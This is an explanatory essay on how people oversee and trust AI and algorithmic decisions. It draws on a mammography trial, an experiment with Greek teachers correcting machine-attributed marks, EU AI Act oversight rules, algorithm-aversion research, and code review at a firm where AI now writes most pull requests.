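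The higher share of cancers found is statistically clearer, but harder to interpret. The total includes only cancers found by screening and interval cancers, so finding more slow-growing cancers that would have caused no symptoms for years raises the share, even if no dangerous cancer is caught sooner. If the procedure had found the same extra cancers and the interval rate had not changed, the share would still have risen to about 78%. Somewhat reassuringly, the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to be harmless.

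In the trial, radiologists with an AI did at least as well as radiologists without one, which is also what Vaccaro and colleagues found on average. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we do not know whether the AI would have done even better by itself. Its success is therefore consistent with the experiments in which people failed to match the AI.

The way the trial used AI may also have avoided some of the problems in the chest X-ray experiment. The score determined how many people looked at a mammogram, which works whether or not radiologists know how to combine probabilities. A mark on an image points radiologists to something they can examine themselves, so they may be less likely to count it twice than a bare percentage. But the trial introduced the sorting and the marks together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed.

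AJMC notes that the trial took place in one country and that less experienced radiologists might get different results. The second concern is reasonable, because the inexperienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment readily followed wrong suggestions. The trial also covered only one round of screening. If the AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, fewer advanced cancers should appear among the same women in the next round.

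## Teachers correcting the same mistake from a person or a machine

The radiologists and fact-checkers often followed a machine when it was wrong, but people also follow colleagues who are wrong. To test whether it matters that the mistake came from a machine, researchers have to show people the same mistake and change only its stated source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece.

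### One mark, two labels

Each teacher took part online and saw one pupil's exercise in their own subject, such as mathematics or Ancient Greek. The exercise had five answers, with a list showing which were right. A first marker had given the work 5 out of 10, and the teacher had to say what mark it deserved.

For about half of the teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the mark of 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithm. They say earlier experiments on algorithm aversion had not varied the direction of the error.

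A mark that is too low resembles a wrong refusal, and one that is too high resembles a wrong acceptance. But a teacher can partly correct a mark, so the researchers measured the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would be 3 points away in either case.

| Error in the suggested mark | Stated source | Average distance from the fair mark | Share of the 3-point error removed |
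|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Colleague | 1.384 | 54% |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | Algorithm | 1.584 | 47% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | Colleague | 1.930 | 36% |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | Algorithm | 1.813 | 40% |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from an algorithm. The unadjusted difference was 0.200 points, a 14% increase over the baseline of 1.384. After adjusting for the teachers' county, subject, age, experience and other characteristics, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.300 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they describe as a 22% increase. The interval also includes the unadjusted difference.

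For the lenient error, the adjusted difference was −0.108, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41. The researchers detected no effect of the label, but the interval is wide enough to include the 0.300 they found for the harsh error. They also report a combined test in which the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors. The separate estimates are less convincing because, if we treat them as independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

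Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) had registered a simpler plan in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, with 600 participants and one group for each label. The public part of the registration does not mention harsh and lenient errors, so it cannot confirm that the researchers planned to compare them before seeing the data. The result for harsh errors remains statistically significant after a standard correction for two comparisons, but the claim that the direction of the error matters deserves more caution.

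### The colleague's mistakes survived too

Even when the mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers removed only 54% of the harsh error and 36% of the lenient one, though they could have found the fair mark by counting the right answers and doubling the number. The harsh error they left was more than four fifths as large as the one left when the mark was labelled as an algorithm's, so most of the failure to correct it did not depend on the mark being attributed to a machine.

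Anchoring is the likely explanation, because the suggested 5 seems to have pulled marks down from 8 and up from 2. Generosity could explain only the increase. But the experiment had no group that saw the work without a suggested mark, so some teachers may have disliked giving very high or very low marks. Others may have thought that a pupil with one right answer deserved more than 2.

The averages also don't show what individual teachers did. Nearly half may have accepted the colleague's harsh mark while the rest corrected it completely, or all of them may have settled on a mark between 6 and 7. In the first case, a school would need to get the teachers who accepted the mark to check it at all, whereas in the second, the teachers had noticed the error but corrected it too little.

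Teachers corrected lenient errors less fully than harsh ones, whether the mark was attributed to an algorithm or a colleague. About 1.8 of the 3 points by which the algorithm's mark was inflated remained after correction, although Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, writes that teachers returned the mark to its fair level. They corrected the colleague's lenient mark just as poorly, so the clear difference between the labels disappeared for lenient errors.

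Every suggested mark in the experiment was wrong, so it measured roughly how often teachers catch wrong marks, but not how often they change correct ones. A school therefore can't tell from the results whether having teachers check the marks is worthwhile.

These results also do not show that pupils would be better off with a human first marker. If a machine made the same harsh errors as a colleague but 13% to 18% less often, pupils would fare equally well with either. The 13% comes from the unadjusted averages and the 18% from the adjusted estimate.

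### Does a strict machine look competent?

After giving their mark, the teachers rated the first marker's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasons. Goulas and colleagues propose that people take harshness as a sign of competence, citing Amabile's *Brilliant but cruel* (1983), an article on how people perceive negative evaluators. On this account, teachers leave a strict machine's mark unchanged because they consider the machine able and accountable, but they don't see a lenient machine that way.

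To test this, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For each rating, they estimated how the label changed it and how it was related to the teacher's distance from the fair mark, then combined the two estimates. Ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73%, and responsibility for 0.143, or 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap, so they can't be separate causes.

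One reason to doubt this explanation is that teachers rated the marker after deciding whether to change the mark. Teachers who had just left a low mark in place might have rated the marker highly to justify their decision, and teachers in a hurry might have accepted the mark and then given careless ratings. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

The ratings also fit the explanation poorly. Teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient errors, and Megalokonomou said the same to Dolan. But the paper's explanation of the 73% depends on the AI label raising perceived ability. If the label lowered perceived ability, the calculation works only if teachers who thought less of the marker corrected less, which is the opposite of the proposed mechanism.

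Teachers may instead have corrected the colleague's harsh mark more firmly because they thought that colleague careless or unkind. This would produce the same difference even if teachers had no special respect for machines. They thought worse of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, but rated the algorithm about the same either way, so strictness did not make the machine look more competent. The experiment cannot settle which explanation is right. The researchers suggest varying what teachers know about the marker, such as its record of accuracy, which would be a better test than asking for ratings afterwards.

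### Which teachers deferred more

When the error was harsh, the label's effect was 0.463 points for teachers younger than 51, 0.442 for those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.533 for humanities teachers, and 0.486 for those who rated their own technological skills highly. The effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, science teachers, and those with less education or less confidence in their technological skills.

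This does not establish that the groups differ. An estimate can be clearly above zero in one group and uncertain in another even if the true effects are the same, and some of the intervals overlap, including those for age. Goulas and colleagues advise caution for this reason. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is less cautious, describing the young, highly educated and technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

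The estimates compare each group's response to the algorithm with its response to a colleague, so they do not measure which group corrects the algorithm more. Suppose younger teachers raised a colleague's harsh mark by 2 points and an algorithm's by 1.5, while older teachers raised both by 1.2. The label would affect only the younger teachers, yet they would still raise the algorithm's mark by more than the older teachers would.

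### How far the result might carry

Each teacher marked one exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents. No real pupil received the mark. The list of right and wrong answers made the task unusually easy, which helps to isolate the label's effect but leaves out most of what makes marking difficult. Teachers might rely more on the machine when they are tired and the work is ambiguous, or they might trust their own judgement more when there is no obvious answer.

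The teachers also knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. Someone who had used a marking program for a year would have seen some of its mistakes, which can change how much people trust it.

The teachers also had no private information about the pupil. In their closing comments, they mentioned illness, missed lessons, learning difficulties and family troubles, and three quarters of the comments that expressed reservations about AI marking concerned moral matters such as these. A teacher who knows that a pupil usually does well has more reason to question a low mark, much as the Allegheny screeners could question a low score after hearing the call. The same knowledge could also make the teacher too generous.

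In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) registered a follow-up experiment on whether context and explanations help teachers distinguish good AI advice from bad. The experiment should show how often teachers reject correct AI marks as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

### A law that relies on such checks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that these include some, but not all, AI systems used in education. A program that marks pupils' work would probably count as high-risk.

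The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable those people to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the causes of the bias do not match how the Act divides responsibility between developers and the organisations that use their systems. For instance, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the school decides how many exercises a teacher must check in an evening.

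The Greek teachers had much of what Article 14 requires. They could change the mark freely, they had the information to see that it was wrong, and they had a low opinion of the algorithm. They still removed less than half of the error when the algorithm's mark was too harsh. General distrust was evidently not enough, though a specific warning might have helped. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiment, teaching students about their likely errors reduced one kind of error but not the other. Megalokonomou told Monash University that people need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a training programme, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

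A warning about machines would also not reduce anchoring on a colleague's mark. A program could instead require the teacher to enter a mark before seeing the suggested one, just as the child-welfare screeners wrote a recommendation before seeing a score. Article 14 allows developers to build in this measure but doesn't require it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks protect against one person copying the other, but both may still anchor on the machine's match.

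None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as education, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the necessary technical standards were late. Systems in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a state school counts as a public authority, it could use an existing marking program for almost four more years before the oversight rules applied.

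### When a check makes a faulty system acceptable

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks that oversight rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an official who would have rejected a doubtful program may accept it if a person will check its decisions. When errors get through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

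The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's observation that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, whereas the Greek teachers had only one to review.

Whether a weak check does harm depends on what the organisation would have done without it. Suppose a program marks 100 pupils 3 points too low, and teachers remove 47% of each error. The pupils then lose 159 points in total instead of 300. If the school would have used the program anyway, the check helps them, provided the teachers do not change too many correct marks. But if the school adopted the program only because teachers would check it, and pupils lost fewer than 159 points under the school's old marking, the promise of a check has made them worse off.

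One reply to Green is that the AI Act does not rely on human oversight alone. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so developers must still meet those requirements when a person checks the output. People are also not uniformly bad at oversight. Green acknowledges the Allegheny screeners as an exception and treats whether better oversight is possible as an open empirical question.

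This is a better answer to the claim that oversight must fail than to the worry about false reassurance. Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, as the Greek teachers could, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. Green would have institutions first decide whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and would require evidence that the proposed oversight works before an agency adopts it. An education ministry could collect some of this evidence cheaply by sending teachers a mixture of correct and incorrect marks, with and without the AI label, and counting how many incorrect marks they fix and how many correct ones they change wrongly.

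## What people expect of machine mistakes, and how errors change trust

Each Greek teacher saw a single wrong mark and knew nothing about the marker's record. People who work with a program for months see it fail many times, and their reaction depends partly on what they expected. Psychologists who study automation think many people believe that machines do their job without error, which few people believe about a colleague. They call this belief the "perfect automation schema".

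High expectations make each error more damaging to trust. Suppose a clerk expects a program to make one mistake in 100 cases and a colleague to make one in seven. If each then makes three mistakes in 20 cases, the colleague has done about as well as the clerk expected, but the program seems broken.

Early laboratory results fit this idea. Students doing a visual detection task rated automated aids above human ones, but were more likely to disregard the automated ones. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) lists 2002 work by Dzindolet and colleagues among the influential papers showing that people rely more on human judgement after seeing an algorithm err.

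### Betting on a person or a formula

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) contains the best-known experiments on how errors change trust in machines. In five studies, 2,367 participants had to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster.

In three of the studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used real application data from past students, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict each student's success as a percentile relative to classmates. Success combined grades, fellow students' respect, the first employer's prestige, and later promotions and raises. In the other two studies, participants ranked American states by how many airline passengers departed from them in 2011, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. The model used the same information as the participants.

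Before the bet, most participants went through 10 or 15 practice cases and learned the right answer to each. Some made their own forecasts, some saw the model's, and some did both. A control group skipped the practice. In the first study, everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The bonus paid $1 for each forecast, out of ten, that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

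The counts behind the table's first column come from *An example data analysis*, which reproduces the first study's results from the original data. The other columns show how often participants later guessed that each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles.

| What participants saw in practice | Chose the model | Guess for the model | Guess for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 47% | 37% |
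| Their own forecasts | 63% | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 37% | 32% |

Seeing the model at work cut the share of people who bet on it from about 64% to 24%. People's choices showed no detectable change when they saw their own mistakes.

The average bonuses imply that the model came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time, and the participants about 14%. People who had not seen the model perform therefore expected far too much of it, and it was reasonable for those who watched it to expect less. But people who had watched only the model had not learned that they overestimated themselves too, and they still put their own success rate at more than twice the real figure.

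This cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who saw both sets of forecasts guessed, on average, that the model was slightly better and still bet on themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each forecaster, and most of those who were equally confident in both chose the human. But participants answered these questions after betting, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

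Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters in practice saw the model do better than the human. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform.

### What the choice cost them

In the first study, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 22.1 percentiles and the participants' by 26.6. Seeing the model put some people off betting on it. If those people were typical forecasters, this raised the average error of the forecasts people bet on by about 1.8 percentiles. Someone who bet on their own forecasts gave up about 22% of the bonus the model would have earned.

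The model's advantage was much larger in the airline task, where it missed by about 4 ranks and the participants by about 8. *Reproducing the original findings* reports that in the larger of the two airline studies, which had 1,036 participants, 54% of those who had seen neither set of forecasts chose the model, as did 60% of those who had seen only their own. Among those who had seen only the model's forecasts, 44% chose it, as did 42% of those who had seen both sets.

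The drop was about 15 percentage points, compared with 40 in the first study. The model's more obvious advantage may partly explain the smaller drop, but the airline participants were also older, took part online and bet on one forecast instead of ten. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this larger study to check their result because some similar studies had found weaker effects. The effect appeared again, but its size evidently depends on the setting.

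The airline study also strongly supports the idea that people expect too much of machines. People with no practice expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it managed 6. They also expected too much of themselves, predicting 17 exact ranks when the true figure was about 2. After practice, they roughly halved both estimates, but their general confidence fell only in the model, not in themselves.

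One possible reason is that people seem to treat an error as a stronger sign of future errors when a machine makes it than when a person does. Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A fixed program does repeat its errors. In Michigan, for example, a faulty wage rule led to fraud accusations against thousands of people. But the participants in these studies had little opportunity to improve, because they received no feedback while making the forecasts that counted.

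### When people prefer the algorithm

In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people trusted algorithms more than they trusted other people. In one, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were all given 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from other people and the rest read that an algorithm had calculated it from other people's guesses, both of which were true.

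The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The average score was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would therefore move to about 150 if the advice came from an algorithm, but only to about 147 if it came from people.

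Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. They also asked other researchers to predict the attraction result, and those researchers expected the opposite.

People still gave the algorithm too little weight. Someone who receives a single stranger's guess should generally move their own estimate halfway towards it. This advice was the average of 415 guesses, so people should have moved much further. In the result that Logg and colleagues call algorithm appreciation, people still discounted the algorithm's advice, but less than they discounted other people's.

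### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Most of Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Neither had the control groups in the aversion studies, and most people in those groups also chose the model. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers have often cited the aversion studies as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, but those studies measured how people's choices change after seeing an algorithm perform.

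People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In the weight experiment, the alternative was other people's advice, while in most of the aversion studies it was the participant's own judgement. People routinely give their own opinions too much weight, so a person who rejects an algorithm in favour of their own view may be overconfident. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People in the aversion studies bet on the model more often when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. But even then, they were less willing to bet on the model once they had seen it perform, so overconfidence cannot explain the whole effect.

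People can also accept advice in part. A person who trusts a program a little less after an error may move 35% of the way towards its next estimate instead of 45%. If the same person has to choose one forecaster for all ten cases, an equally small loss of trust may be enough to change the choice, which would make the effect on behaviour look far larger.

Logg and colleagues found that professionals who made forecasts regularly, including national security experts, relied less on an algorithm's advice than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. A supervisor in an organisation usually has professional experience, has seen the program fail and is comparing it with their own opinion, all of which make aversion more likely. A customer who is new to a program may well trust it too much.

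Unpredictable tasks can make people averse to algorithms even without these conditions. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error, so a given increase in error bothers them more when it spoils a perfect forecast than when it worsens a bad one. In an invented example, a model always misses by 20 points, while a person is exactly right a quarter of the time and otherwise misses by 32. The person's average miss is 24, so the model is more accurate. But someone who minds a miss of 32 hardly more than a miss of 20 may prefer the person for the chance of a perfect answer. This explanation does not fit the airline studies well, because participants there thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

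Errors can also affect more than trust. Renier and colleagues (2021) told some people that an algorithm had made an error and told others that a person had made the same error. People found the error harder to accept from the algorithm, but they blamed the algorithm less. A customer can therefore stop using a program without holding it responsible for the error.

Newer experiments suggest that seeing errors does not always turn people against AI. The fact-checkers who worked with GPT-4o learned the right answer after every statement, so they regularly saw it mislead them, yet they gave its estimates nearly the right weight. This may be because the estimates were probabilities. A 70% chance already includes the possibility of error, so an error is less surprising. The fact-checkers could also combine the AI's estimate with their own information instead of permanently choosing one or the other.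 Low trust does not always lead to more overrides either, as the Greek teachers showed.

### From one failure to others

People who see a machine fail may draw conclusions about other machines as well as that one. Longoni and colleagues (2023) found that a government algorithm's failure lowered people's expectations of other algorithms more than an official's failure lowered their expectations of other officials. The researchers attribute this to people thinking that algorithms are more alike than people are.

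This inference is sometimes sound. Two copies of a program will make the same mistakes, and even language models from different families share many of theirs, as described earlier. But a benefits agency's fraud detector and its appointment scheduler may have nothing in common except the agency that uses them. If a scandal over the fraud detector leads staff to override the scheduler too, they will probably overturn many correct decisions.

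People also expect a single machine to perform more consistently across tasks than it does. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports experiments in which people overestimated AI agents' ability relative to their own and expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others. They kept this expectation even after seeing evidence against it, and never fully learned the agents' strengths and weaknesses.

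### Judging a machine by what people find hard

With another person, it is usually safe to assume that ability carries over. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add two numbers. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it may fail. They call this habit human projection and describe it with a simple formula:

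perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, people correctly judge which tasks are hard for the AI, and at 1 they assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for it as for people.

Researchers gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is now very old. The adults answered 67% correctly and ChatGPT 82%. The adults did far worse on some questions than on others, but ChatGPT got roughly a fifth wrong however hard the questions were for people.

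The 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's answers thought, on average, that it had about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest. They overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. They gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of being right in 43% of their predictions, while another group, who predicted how a random person would do, gave a 100% chance in only 14%. People thus seem to expect perfection from a machine on particular questions, mainly those that look easy.

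Participants then saw whether ChatGPT had answered another question correctly, and could revise their prediction about a hard one. A correct answer to a question that 90% of people get wrong raised their expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a correct answer to one that only 10% get wrong. A wrong answer to the easier kind of question lowered expectations by about 6 points more than a wrong answer to the harder kind. Participants reasoned similarly about other people, for whom difficulty does predict performance.

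### How a right answer can mislead

An invented example shows how this reasoning leads a user to accept errors. The user believes that an AI assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and has the following beliefs about each type.

| | Strong assistant | Weak assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of answering a hard question correctly | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of answering an easy question correctly | 98% | 85% |

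At first, the user expects the assistant to be wrong on 8.5% of easy questions. Checking an answer costs £1 of the user's time and an undetected error costs £15, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above about 6.7%. The user therefore checks the easy answers.

The assistant then answers a hard question correctly. A strong assistant is four times as likely as a weak one to do this, so the user now thinks there is an 80% chance that it is strong. The error rate the user expects on easy questions falls to 4.6%, and the user stops checking those answers.

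Suppose the assistant is actually wrong on 18% of questions, whether they are easy or hard for people. Over the next 100 easy questions, the user saves £100 by not checking and loses £270 to errors that a careful check would have caught. The user wrongly assumed that success on a hard question was evidence of accuracy on easy ones, though their arithmetic was correct.

The same beliefs can also make the user give up too soon. If the assistant had first gotten an easy question wrong, the user would have thought it almost certainly weak and expected it to answer only 27% of hard questions correctly, when it actually answers 82% correctly. The user would probably start answering the hard questions themselves again, even though the assistant would help most with those.

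Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found real cases of the first mistake. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its answer to another, and let them revise their prediction. In one case, people saw a correct answer to an economics question about how much of an extra $100 a household would spend. This made them more confident that the model could work out a sum using only small whole numbers, but Llama-2 70B got the sum wrong. In another, the model kept track of which positions three footballers were playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

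For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction. Seeing an answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs where a change was likely, collected nearly 19,000 responses, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. The model's average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so people appear to generalise more readily from failures than from successes.

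### Do better models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether people could tell which questions various language models would get right. They scored each prediction with the formula

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the probability that people give to a correct answer. The number α sets the importance of doubting the wrong answers. If α is 1, the formula suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If α is 99, it suits a user who wants to be 99% sure.

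GPT-4 scored highest of eight models for the relaxed user, at 0.569 on a scale with a maximum of 1. It scored lowest for the cautious user, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that people can become overconfident about more capable models, which then do worse where mistakes have serious consequences.

This is plausible, because a model that gives more right answers will raise people's confidence even on the questions it gets wrong. But the result is weaker than it sounds. When α is 99, the scaled score is almost entirely people's average doubt about a model's wrong answers, so the scores mean that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. These estimates come from the study's small language model and 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap of one percentage point may be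 noise.

The scaling also hides how many errors each model makes. Suppose a better model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and people give each of those answers a 62% chance of being right, while a worse model gets 60 wrong and people give each a 61% chance. If people rely on answers in proportion to their confidence, they will accept about 12 errors from the better model and 37 from the worse one. A firm that chose Alpaca over GPT-4 because of the scores would probably have regretted it.

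The models in both papers are now several generations old, so the examples may no longer apply. If a model answers every school mathematics question correctly, nobody can be misled by its mistakes on them. But the same reasoning could still lead people astray wherever a newer model is good at some parts of a job and unexpectedly bad at others.

### More experience did not cure it

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether 117 people would learn an AI's strengths over 60 rounds of practice. In each round, participants assigned a mathematics question to either a human or an AI and were then told whether the answer was correct. Half of the questions were blue and easy for people, who got 78% right. The other half were green and hard for people, who got 23% right. The AI got 66% right on both colours. The best policy was to give the blue questions to humans and the green ones to the AI.

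At the end, participants made a final decision covering ten questions of each colour. When the AI had a name, appeared to type its answers and acted like a familiar chatbot, 55% of participants chose the best policy and 34% gave the AI all the questions. When the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave it all the questions. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the difference in how many gave the AI all the questions amounts to about 11 people, and the researchers changed several features at once. Still, the result is a useful warning for firms that give software a human name and manner hoping to make people comfortable with it.

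Giving every question to the AI was only modestly worse than the best policy. The AI would answer about 13 of the 20 questions correctly, compared with 14 under the best policy and 10 if people answered them all. These participants had also seen the AI fail about a third of the time, and many still gave it too much work, which is the opposite of algorithm aversion. However, the humans they could choose were strangers, and the AI was almost three times as good as those strangers at the green questions, so its advantage was easy to see.

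### Errors that look strange

The kind of mistake matters too, even when the answers are equally useless. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes answers a different question from the one the user asked. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or name the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could have misheard the question the first way, while the baby food answer is much stranger.

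The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which parents had asked a chatbot the same question in different words. Other parents rated the two answers as equally useless, but one was a far more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed one version or the other to 905 current or expecting parents. Strange errors reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use the chatbot, or about 6 people and 15, so the evidence about actual use is weak.

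Parents rated a large majority of the chatbot Dewey's answers as highly useful. A person who gives a strange answer is probably confused or not listening, so it makes sense to ask someone else. But a chatbot's strange answer may be little help in predicting its next one.

### What this means for a firm

A supervisor's trust in a program depends on how many errors it makes, which ones the supervisor notices, and how strange they look. Suppose one program makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and staff notice 8 of them because they are absurd. Another makes 30 errors in 1,000 decisions, but staff notice only 6 because they look reasonable. Staff may well trust the second program more and check it less, although it makes three times as many errors.

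Refusing someone can also hide whether the refusal was a mistake. A supervisor in the position of a bail judge therefore sees the machine's wrong acceptances but never its wrong refusals. They would probably lose trust in its acceptances and keep trusting its refusals, whatever the true error rates, and their overrides would then push the organisation towards refusing more people.

Supervisors need to see a program's errors to learn where to look for them. Hiding the errors could keep trust high, since Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose mistakes they never see. But it would be better to show supervisors the program's record for each type of case, next to the record of people doing the same work. Participants in the aversion studies instead saw forecasts one at a time and had to work out for themselves whether the human or the algorithm was doing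 better.

Firms can also let staff adjust the output within limits. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. If staff can move a forecast by at most 5 percentiles, no adjustment can add more than 5 percentiles to its error, so the firm gains their cooperation while limiting any loss of accuracy.

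Developers could also try to remove the most absurd errors. This should make people more willing to use a program, but it can weaken supervision, because absurd errors are the easiest to catch. Suppose a program makes 10 absurd errors and 10 plausible ones in 1,000 decisions, and a supervisor catches 95% of the absurd ones and 40% of the plausible ones. On average, the supervisor misses 6.5 errors. If the developer removes all the absurd errors, the program makes half as many errors, but the supervisor still misses 6. If the supervisor then trusts the program more and catches only 30% of the plausible errors, the number missed rises to 7, which is more than before the program improved.

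## Software firms reviewing code written by AI

AI now writes much of the code at some software firms, and its mistakes often look as reasonable as its correct work. These firms already had a process for reviewing code when people wrote all of it. A developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and colleagues can comment, ask for revisions or approve it. After approval, someone merges the changes into the shared program. If they later cause trouble, someone may revert them, which means undoing them with another change.

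Reviewers can err by merging a faulty change (a wrong acceptance) or by blocking a sound one (a wrong refusal). A wrong refusal often causes little more than a delay, because the author can explain or revise the change. Adding review as a second check therefore has fairly small drawbacks, provided that reviewers have time to read the code.

### A firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the AI tools without limiting how much anyone used them.

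By April 2026 the average active developer at the company was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Because developers chose when to start using AI, it is uncertain how much of the increase AI caused. The study's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

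| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

The company also had more developers by then, so the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

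Suppose the company had 100 pull requests in early 2025 and 310 a year later, divided according to the shares in the table. The number that received a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The company was doing more careful human review, but most of the additional code did not receive it. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

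Review also became slower. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merging. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. These times include waiting, so they do not show whether reviewers spent longer reading.

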